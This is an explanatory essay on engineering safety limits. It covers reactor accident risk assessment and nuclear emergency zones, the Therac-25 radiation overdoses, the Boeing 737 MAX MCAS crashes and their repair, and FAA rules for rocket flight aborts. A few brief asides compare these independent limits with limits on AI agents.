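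Nobody had much evidence that the emergency cooling would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the test proved little about how a real one would behave, but it showed that the Atomic Energy Commission's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable. The agency tried to keep the result from the public.

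### From the worst case to its probability

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that while everyone trusted containment, "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero" for the public. Once that trust was lost, the AEC had to concede that a disaster like the one described in WASH-740 was possible and argue that it was improbable enough to accept.

That argument depended on estimates of probability, and the experts' estimates differed widely. One dispute was over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safety advisers, put it at one in a thousand. Epler had included common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate protections. This had happened at a West German reactor, where a manufacturing defect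 disabled the shutdown relays.

In Britain, F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 that regulators plot the size of each possible release against its probability and draw a line that no accident may cross. A limit on average harm alone would require a release ten times larger to be ten times less likely. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he drew a steeper line that required large releases to be even rarer. Regulators can apply his curve only if they know the probability of each release.

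In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the probabilities of serious reactor accidents. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of broken parts. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, and each fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 in 10,000. But if a fire in a shared power cable also stops both pumps on 1 in 1,000 occasions, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000, and a third pump on the same cable would barely reduce it. A fault tree shows that the cable matters more than the pumps, but only if the analyst thought to include the cable.

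The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes *The Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melting at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that regulators were used to. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and much less came from a large broken pipe, the accident around which the Atomic Energy Commission had designed its rules.

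CCNR's *Introductory Note*, by a Canadian campaign group, quotes the final report's worst case as 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers over the following decades and $14 billion in property damage. The number of early deaths is close to that in WASH-740. But the executive summary, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), emphasised that other kinds of accident and natural disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, so it left out the cancers. It also compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain estimates for reactors. After heavy criticism, the NRC partly disowned the study in January 1979.

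### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain out. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators were misled by their instruments into thinking the reactor had too much water. They turned the emergency cooling down, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a major risk, but the AEC's rules had neglected it.

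Containment worked even though prevention had failed. The building withstood a hydrogen burn inside it, and about 20 tonnes of molten material reached the bottom of the steel vessel without getting through. People nearby received very small doses of radiation, although well over 100,000 of them left home for a time. The 1967 task force was right that containment of a large reactor might fail after a melt, but the building was still worth having.

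The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had no containment building over its core. Its designers had enclosed some of the pipes in strong compartments, to contain the pipe breaks they considered credible. During a test, with several safety systems switched off, the power surged and the explosion threw aside the reactor's lid, which weighed about 1,000 tonnes. The shutdown system contributed, because a design flaw made the control rods briefly increase the power as they went in.

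The authorities evacuated everyone within 30 kilometres (19 miles) of Chernobyl. For a 3,200-megawatt (thermal) reactor like that one, the 1950 formula gives 17.9 miles. The agreement is partly luck. Fallout also badly contaminated some villages more than 100 miles away, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh farms until 2012.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami led to the failure of both prevention and containment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's owner had prepared for a wave of about 5.7 metres, but this one was about 14 metres high. It flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once. Three cores melted, and their containment vessels, which were small and of an early General Electric design, overheated and leaked. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, had warned in 1986 that WASH-1400 gave this type of vessel about a 90 per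 cent chance of failing in a core melt. The 1975 report's probabilistic analysis had identified the weakness 36 years before the accident, but owners had only partly corrected it.

The tsunami also exposed a gap in how regulators assessed risk: studying one reactor at a time, much as EPA's rule considers a single vessel, misses an accident that destroys three. Evacuating a wide area in a hurry can itself kill people. More than 150,000 people left, under orders or by choice, and officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute over 2,000 deaths, many of them among elderly people, to the evacuation and its aftermath.

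The three accidents allow a rough check on the probabilities. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Over that time, the older assumption of one in a million per year gives an expected 0.02 core melts, and WASH-1400's figure of one in 17,000 gives about 1.2. There have been three accidents, involving five large reactors. The older assumption was therefore too low by a factor of at least 100. Chernobyl is not a fair test of WASH-1400's figure, because WASH-1400 studied two American designs.

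Regulators kept the method and added more detail about containment. In a study of five American plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1987) estimated how often the cores would melt and how the containment buildings would perform. It defined overall risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, which is again the expected loss and can hide the worst case.

### Emergency zones for small reactors

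Since 1980 the United States has required detailed emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of a large reactor. People may live there, unlike in the 1950 exclusion zone, but the authorities must be ready to shelter or evacuate them. The NRC based the distance partly on the results of WASH-1400.

In November 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a different rule for small modular reactors and other new designs. Instead of accepting a 10-mile emergency planning zone, the owner may calculate one that covers the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem of radiation in the four days after a release, and where people would need prompt protection planned in advance. One rem is about three years of natural background radiation for an average American. If the zone ends at the plant's fence, the NRC does not require a dedicated emergency plan for the people outside.

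There is a good case for giving a smaller reactor a smaller zone, because it has less radioactive material to release. One module designed by the American company NuScale produces 250 megawatts of heat, for which the 1950 formula gives 5 miles. One hour after shutdown, it would still produce about 3.4 megawatts by the decay-heat rule. As a passive safeguard, the module sits in a pool that can absorb this heat without pumps.

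But under the 2023 rule, the owner must consider the likelihood of accidents as well as their size, so the calculation now includes the judgement that was implicit in the word "credible". The answer also depends on what counts as one reactor. NuScale's design puts six modules in a shared pool. If a single event could damage all six, the relevant power is their combined 1,500 megawatts, and the 1950 formula gives a distance of 12 miles.

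The rule took effect in December 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final versions by November 2026, so how owners calculate these zones may change again.

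## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: software without an independent limit

In the 1960s General Electric wanted American regulators to rely on a reactor's emergency cooling instead of a stronger containment building. In the 1970s the maker of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, made a similar choice. It relied on checks in the machine's software and left out many of the independent limits, devices that could block the beam even when the computer was wrong.

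### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982, and hospitals installed eleven. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could treat patients in two ways. For tumours near the skin it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, then passed the X-rays through a cone-shaped filter to even them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that this treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the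 patient could receive a massive overdose.

Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with interlocks, electrical or mechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in the right position. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had them. AECL and a French partner had built that model by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks. One programmer wrote its software over several years, reusing some code from the earlier models.

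AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The analysis covered faulty computer parts but left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, even though the software was the machine's most important safeguard.

### Six overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients radiation overdoses to small areas of the body. A typical single radiation treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

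| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, perhaps twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Needed skin grafts; minor lasting disability |
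| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in a later test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The cause is clearest for the two accidents in Tyler. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed that the machine was ready. But one part of the software had already read the first entry and begun to set the magnets for X-rays. This took about eight seconds, and that part did not register a correction finished within that time. Another part, running at the same time, used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The beam was now set for X-rays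 and the turntable for electrons, and no check compared the two settings.

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The display showed a dose of only 6 units out of the 202 she had ordered. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed "P" for "proceed". The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table to fetch help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

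The Therac-25 measured the dose during treatment, but its instrument gave far too low a reading when the beam was so intense. At Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator started the beam five times before the software required a full reset. Neither the operator nor the machine could rely on the dose reading to stop the beam during an extreme overdose.

### The same error on the Therac-20

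After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the same thing could happen on his Therac-20, which shared some of the software. His department used the machine for teaching. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week, then the trouble stopped for months. Borger worked out that beginners made unusual corrections at the keyboard, some of which triggered the same programming error.

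The error harmed no patients on the Therac-20, where its worst outcome was a blown fuse. Leveson and Turner explain that separate circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on in this condition. The error may even have occurred more often on the Therac-20 in Chicago than on the Therac-25 in Tyler, which had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there.

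The interlocks also concealed the error, protecting patients from it for years. AECL reused software routines from the Therac-20 in the new machine. A good record with the interlocks in place was little evidence that the software would be safe without them. An interlock that trips repeatedly is a sign of a fault somewhere, but at Chicago nobody looked for one until they heard about the Texas accidents.

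### Fixing errors one at a time

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton overdose. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, changed the switch design, and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the hospital's physicist ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

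In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a sensor, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator requested the same in November, as did the clinic's lawyer in January 1986, but AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted a full reset after any dose-rate fault, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" to resume treatment from five to three.

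After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it. That made the known error harder to trigger but left any others in place. In January 1987 a different error caused the second Yakima overdose. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light.

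A sensor on the turntable would probably have prevented this accident. It might not have prevented those at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position shown on the screen but the beam was wrong. In February 1987 AECL announced a circuit that could deal with both kinds of failure. It measured the radiation directly and shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the computer was doing. Designers of such a circuit don't need to know which error produced the pulse. AECL had planned the circuit after the Tyler accidents but had not yet fitted it at Yakima, and one of its managers said the planned changes would have prevented the overdose there. The Vancouver clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

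The FDA, the American medical regulator, told AECL to advise hospitals not to use the Therac-25 routinely until the company had fitted hardware protection. Edward Miller, who worked on the case at the FDA, later wrote that nobody could be sure they had found every dangerous software error, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software errors alone, or on any single cause. AECL had no proper system for following up reports of injuries, and it told hospitals that no other patients had been hurt when it had reason to know otherwise. Better management might have stopped the accidents after the first or second patient, but the first overdose could still have happened, because it needed only an undiscovered error and a beam that the software alone controlled. Software often controls the hardware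 backups that equipment still has, as Leveson observed 30 years later in *The Therac-25*, so these backups may not be independent.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the plane flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

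The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the country's accident investigators, describe how the original version worked:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS acted on the reading from one.
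2. If that reading was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel.
4. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it moved the stabiliser again.

In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing later extended the system to lower speeds, where a control surface has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) and AirInsight report this change, based on the findings of Indonesia's accident investigators.

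### A limit on each activation but none on the total

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately. MCAS measured each movement from the stabiliser's current position, so nothing in its design limited the total movement. In normal flight after take-off, the stabiliser can move only a little under 5 degrees further nose-down before it reaches its stop.

- At 0.6 degrees per activation: about eight activations to reach the stop
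- At 2.5 degrees per activation: two

If the pilots didn't touch the thumb switch, MCAS stopped after one movement and didn't activate again until the angle-of-attack reading had fallen. Even a brief tap on the switch reset it, so it could activate again while the reading was still high. A pilot who corrected a little and then let go therefore ended up worse off than one who did nothing.

The Ethiopian flight described below shows this. Pilots read the stabiliser's position on a scale where one unit is one degree and full nose-down is about zero. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1. The captain brought it back only to 2.4, and the second activation moved it to 0.4.

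Larger corrections delay the problem without removing it. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by *a* degrees each time and the pilot reverses *c* of them, the stabiliser has moved by this much after *n* activations:

total = n × (a − c)

If the system moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at each activation and the pilot reverses only 2.3, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of position after 20 activations. A cap on the total movement would hold however often the system acted. Similarly, limiting an AI agent to small payments does not limit the total it can spend if it can make them repeatedly.

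Earlier 737s had another protection, the column cut-out. If a pilot pulled back on the control column while the automatic system was moving the stabiliser nose-down, switches connected to the column stopped the movement. Almost any pilot pulls back when the nose drops, so this limit worked even if the pilot had not diagnosed the fault or followed a checklist. Boeing designed MCAS to operate in steep manoeuvres, in which pilots also pull back, so it made MCAS bypass the cut-out, which would otherwise have stopped the system when it was needed.

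That left two switches on the console between the pilots, which disconnected the electric motor from the stabiliser. They were a hard limit, but the pilots had to recognise the problem and use them. Using them also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by its worst effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. The usual scale for large airliners is as follows.

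| Rating | Effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

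The scale requires larger accidents to be rarer, as Farmer's line does for reactors. Suppose 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million hours in total. The scale would allow a "major" failure 12 times a year and a "catastrophic" one about once in 800 years. The regulations also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it counted on the pilots to correct it. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would easily notice the stabiliser moving and correct it at once, and that they could hold the aircraft level with the column alone. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the switches on the console. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

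In effect, Boeing treated the pilots as a safeguard when it estimated how bad the failure could be. EPA's worst-case calculation for a chemical plant would exclude any safeguard that depends on a person reacting in time. If Boeing had applied that rule to MCAS, it would have had to assume that the stabiliser could reach its stop, and it could not have defended the "major" rating. Boeing then could not have let a single faulty vane trigger the system.

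Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but without the false warnings that a faulty vane would also produce. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* relays Indonesian findings that Boeing also did not simulate the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. The NTSB's account differs on the first point, recording tests up to the system's maximum authority. In March 2016, after revising MCAS for low speeds, Boeing reconsidered the rating and left it unchanged.

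MCAS may well have met the target for this rating. Before regulators grounded the MAX, false readings are known to have triggered MCAS on two aircraft in a fleet of nearly 400, which is rare enough for a "major" failure. Boeing's mistake was to underestimate how severe a failure would be, and evidence that the vanes were reliable would not have revealed that.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off on a domestic flight in Indonesia with a vane on the captain's side that read about 20 degrees too high because a workshop had set it wrongly during a repair. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. After several activations the captain used the console switches to turn the system off. He turned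 it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel.

The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings, but nobody recorded the shaking column or the use of the switches in the aircraft's log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated twice after they raised the flaps. It worked only with the flaps up, so it stopped when they lowered them again for almost two minutes. After they raised the flaps again, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew corrected each movement, though not fully towards the end, and never used the console switches. The aircraft hit the Java Sea and all 189 people on board died.

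On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If a false reading caused repeated nose-down movements, pilots were to turn off the console switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The FAA regarded this as temporary, but MCAS itself stayed as it was.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and the reading from the captain's vane jumped to 59 degrees above the other's. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds, and about three seconds after it stopped the captain began to correct the movement. He corrected the second activation more fully, and the crew then used the console switches, as the new instructions required. This also disabled the thumb switches while the stabiliser was still well out of position. The first officer tried the hand wheel and told the captain it wasn't working. The engines were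 still near take-off power, and at high speed the air presses so hard on the stabiliser that the wheel becomes very difficult to turn.

About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder showed two brief movements from the thumb switches, which suggests someone had turned the electric motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. The nose dropped, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

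### Crew response and training

MCAS was arguably not the only cause of these crashes. One crew faced a similar failure and landed safely. The Indonesian report blamed the pilots and the airline's maintenance as well as Boeing, and DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists poor pilot training among the main factors. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. American investigators replied that it paid too little attention to the crew, who they believed could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

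Some of this criticism is justified. If the Ethiopian crew had reduced power early, the hand wheel would have been easier to turn. A correctly set vane would also have prevented the Lion Air crash, even with the design unchanged.

But Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS, and neither aircraft that crashed had a cockpit indicator to warn of a faulty vane, as the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* notes. A warning that the two vanes disagreed should have been standard on every MAX, but because of a fault in the display software, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. The pilots had to find the right procedure while several other alarms were going off. Boeing had followed guidance that pilots would react within three seconds, but the Ethiopian captain's first correction came about 12 seconds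 after the stabiliser began to move, when MCAS had already completed its full movement.

Three crews faced this failure, and one landed safely. The sample is tiny, and better training would probably have improved the odds, but training could not have changed how far MCAS could move the stabiliser if a crew was slow or confused. The assumption that a person will always step in correctly is just as doubtful when that person is approving an AI agent's actions.

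### The repair

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made three changes to MCAS.

- **Two vanes:** The software compares both readings and prevents MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the two flights that crashed were about 20 and 59 degrees.
- **One activation:** MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too high. The thumb switch no longer resets it. The angle has to return to a low value first.
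- **A limit on the total:** MCAS stops if the stabiliser passes a set position. That position leaves enough movement in the elevator, the hinged surface that the column controls, for a pilot to manage the aircraft's pitch by using the column alone.

Comparing the vanes makes a false activation less likely. The other two changes limit what a false activation can do, even if both vanes are wrong together. In November 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze in nearly the same position during a flight off the south coast of France. This was a common-cause failure, since water had entered both sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board. On a repaired MAX, two frozen vanes could give matching false readings and set off MCAS, but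 it would act only once and the pilots could still hold the nose up.

The new limit is software that runs in the flight control computers, so it is less independent than the Therac-25's pulse circuit. While reviewing the repair, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser even if MCAS worked correctly, and pilots would have had to react quickly. Boeing therefore added a monitor that compares the trim commands from the two flight control computers and stops any erroneous command. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, a safe landing not depend on how fast the crew carries out a procedure.

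## Rocket launches: ending a flight before it can reach people

Most large rockets carry a separate system whose only job is to end the flight, whereas the limit Boeing added to the 737 MAX is software in the same computers that help fly the aircraft. If a rocket strays too far off course, its system shuts down the engines or fires explosive charges that split open the propellant tanks. The owner loses the rocket, but the wreckage should fall where nobody lives. Engineers call this work range safety, and American regulations call deliberately ending a flight a "flight abort".

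Some small rockets don't need an abort system, because they have too little energy to reach anyone. Their operators clear an area of people and show that nothing the rocket does could cause harm outside it. Keeping an explosives store at a safe distance from houses protects people in much the same way. But a rocket that can reach orbit can reach almost anywhere on Earth, so its operator needs another way to protect people.

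### Predicting where a rocket would land

During the flight, the safety system keeps calculating where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Engineers call this place the instantaneous impact point. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the calculation is short:

t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) ÷ g

d = u × t

Here h is the rocket's height, v its upward speed, u its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The rocket takes t seconds to fall and lands a distance d from the point on the ground below it. Suppose it is 30 km up, climbing at 700 metres per second and heading out to sea at 1,000 metres per second.

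- Time to fall: (700 + √(700² + 2 × 9.8 × 30,000)) ÷ 9.8 = 177 seconds
- Distance: 1,000 × 177 = 177 km

Suppose the steering fails and the engines accelerate the rocket sideways, towards a coast, at 20 metres per second squared. After one second the rocket has moved only 10 metres towards the coast, but its impact point has moved about 3.5 km.

Before the launch, engineers work out limits that the impact point must not cross, and the system aborts the flight if the point crosses one. The limits have to be well short of any town because wreckage scatters. Heavy engine parts fly further than thin sheets of metal, which slow down quickly and drift with the wind.

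American regulations also require an abort if the system loses reliable tracking data and the rocket could cross a limit. Similarly, a computer that denies access by default blocks any request it can't verify. But blowing up a rocket above a city could drop debris on people it would otherwise have passed over, so engineers must set the limits to avoid aborts that would increase the total risk.

### Expected and conditional casualties

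The FAA licenses commercial launches as well as aircraft. Its rule on acceptable risk, 14 CFR 450.101, appears in eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, an online copy of the regulations. It counts casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, and sets three main limits for each launch:

- The public as a whole: at most 0.0001 expected casualties, leaving out people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites
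- Any one member of the public: at most a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty
- Aircraft: at most a 1 in a million chance that dangerous debris hits one

An analyst calculates expected casualties for each possible failure, in the same way as expected loss, and adds up the results. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million that would cause 1,000 casualties contributes 0.0001. If nothing else could go wrong, the launch would just meet the limit for the public as a whole, even though that failure would be a disaster.

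The rule therefore includes a separate test that assumes the failure has already happened. The average number of casualties that would follow, called the conditional expected casualties, may not exceed 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable type of failure in any significant period of flight. The imaginary disaster exceeds this limit by a factor of a million. According to the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), an operator who can't meet the limit must either use flight abort or show that the rocket is reliable enough.

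The two tests diverge as rockets improve. Suppose a rocket can fail in only one way. This is how much harm the 0.0001 limit would allow by itself:

| Chance of failure per launch | Average casualties allowed if it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

The expected-casualty limit, like the aviation severity scale, allows a more severe failure if it is rarer. For a new rocket that fails on one flight in ten, this limit and the conditional test give the same result. For a rocket that fails once in 1,000 flights, the expected-casualty limit alone would let the operator expose people to a failure 100 times worse.

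The conditional figure is still an average. Suppose that after a certain failure the debris nearly always lands in the sea, but has a 1 in a million chance of hitting a stadium and causing 1,000 casualties. The conditional expected casualties are 0.001, which passes. The test assumes that the rocket fails, but still weights casualties by how likely the debris is to land in each place. A stricter test based only on the worst place it could land would probably rule out every orbital launch.

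### The abort system's reliability and independence

Older American rules required abort systems much more widely. Under Part 450, the set of rules that includes 450.101, operators no longer need one for every mission (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021, *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*). If an operator relies on flight abort and a foreseeable failure could cause more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties, the system must have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. This requirement applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and any on the ground. The operator can use a system that meets a more general standard if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01.

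Proving a reliability of 0.999 by testing alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, because a system that failed slightly more than once in 1,000 attempts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many (0.999 to the power of 2,995 is 0.05). Destroying 3,000 rockets in tests is impractical, so the operator combines tests of the parts with an analysis of the design.

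Unlike the EPA in its worst-case calculation, the FAA gives credit for an active safeguard such as an abort system, but it also makes the operator calculate what happens if the system fails. If a stray rocket would cause ten casualties on average without an abort and none with one, a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts reduces the average to 0.01, but a failed abort would still cause ten on average.

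This calculation also assumes that the rocket and its abort system don't fail for the same reason. If both used the same navigation unit, one wrong reading could send the rocket towards a town and make the abort system calculate that the rocket was safely out at sea. Engineers have traditionally avoided such common-cause failures by giving the abort system its own batteries, wiring and source of tracking data. The FAA's current section on highly reliable systems sets the 0.999 target without listing which parts must be separate, but applicants must submit a diagram of the whole system and explain how they check the tracking data.

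For decades, a safety officer on the ground decided whether to abort a flight. The officer watched the rocket's predicted impact point on a screen and could send a destruct command by radio. The officer did not work for the team flying the rocket, which made the decision somewhat independent. In February 2017, SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from Florida that relied on an automatic system instead. Onboard computers compare the rocket's position and speed with stored limits and can fire the destruct charges without a signal from the ground.

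An automatic system reacts faster than an officer. In the example of the rocket pushed towards the coast, the impact point would move more than 10 km if an officer took three seconds to decide. An automatic system also keeps working if the radio link fails, and it needs fewer people and less radar. But it will apply a limit even if the limit is wrong, and it can't notice a danger missing from its rules, as an officer might. I still expect speed to matter more on most flights, but using an automatic system makes it more important to check the limits before launch.

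### Starship's delayed break-up in April 2023

SpaceX's Starship is the largest rocket ever flown, at about 120 metres tall. On its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023, several engines failed, and the rocket lost its steering and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The automatic system fired its charges, but Starship stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds, by the estimate of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. SpaceX later reported that all the detonators had fired as expected, but that it had not anticipated the delay.

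The abort system had worked as designed, but the flight had not ended. This would have counted as a success in a reliability figure for the detonators. In the earlier example, 40 seconds of steady sideways thrust would move the impact point about 125 km. Starship was already over water, and because it was tumbling, its engines did not push steadily in one direction. A rocket that could still steer might have travelled far after the abort command.

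The wording of the American rule only partly covers this problem. It requires operators to allow for the delay between a violation of an abort rule and when the safety system "is expected to activate", but on Starship the long delay came after activation. Another clause requires operators to account for the physics of how hazards arise, which arguably covers the time a rocket takes to break up. A command to stop an AI agent can also take effect late.

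The FAA closed its investigation in September 2023 and listed 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the abort system. SpaceX strengthened the system before the second flight that November.

### Debris in the path of airliners

Breaking up a rocket protects a town ahead of it, but also scatters it into many pieces that may take a long time to fall. Starship's route from Texas crosses busy airways over the Caribbean. When the FAA approved the flights in 2022, it predicted a "minor or minimal" effect on air traffic, according to *We're Too Close to the Debris*, a ProPublica investigation (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026).

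Starship upper stages broke up on 16 January and 6 March 2025, scattering burning debris over the region. SpaceX concluded that the January debris came from the abort system, which had triggered automatically and broken up the vehicle as designed.

AVweb's *FAA Warns of Growing Space Launch Risks to Aircraft* describes two ways the FAA keeps aircraft away from debris. Pilots avoid an aircraft hazard area throughout the launch window. Controllers activate a debris response area only after something has gone wrong, and then route aircraft around it. In early 2025, those emergency closures gave pilots little or no warning. One aircraft with 283 people on board ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. No aircraft was hit, but it's hard to tell how close any came because, as Vogell and colleagues report, neither SpaceX nor the government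 has released the company's estimates of where the debris fell.

Before the ninth flight on 27 May 2025, the FAA extended the aircraft hazard area from about 885 nautical miles to about 1,600 (roughly 1,640 to 2,960 km), past the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands. The agency attributed the extension to an updated safety analysis and SpaceX's plan to reuse a booster for the first time. It also required SpaceX to launch when air traffic was lighter.

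The area can grow in this way because the limit for aircraft is a probability. An operator has to keep aircraft out of places where the chance of a hit is above 1 in a million. If two rockets in a row break up, analysts have reason to raise their estimate of the chance of failure, and more airspace then exceeds the limit, even though debris from a third rocket would not necessarily travel further. Some debris may fall outside an aircraft hazard area, because the area is based on this probability and not on the greatest distance debris can reach.

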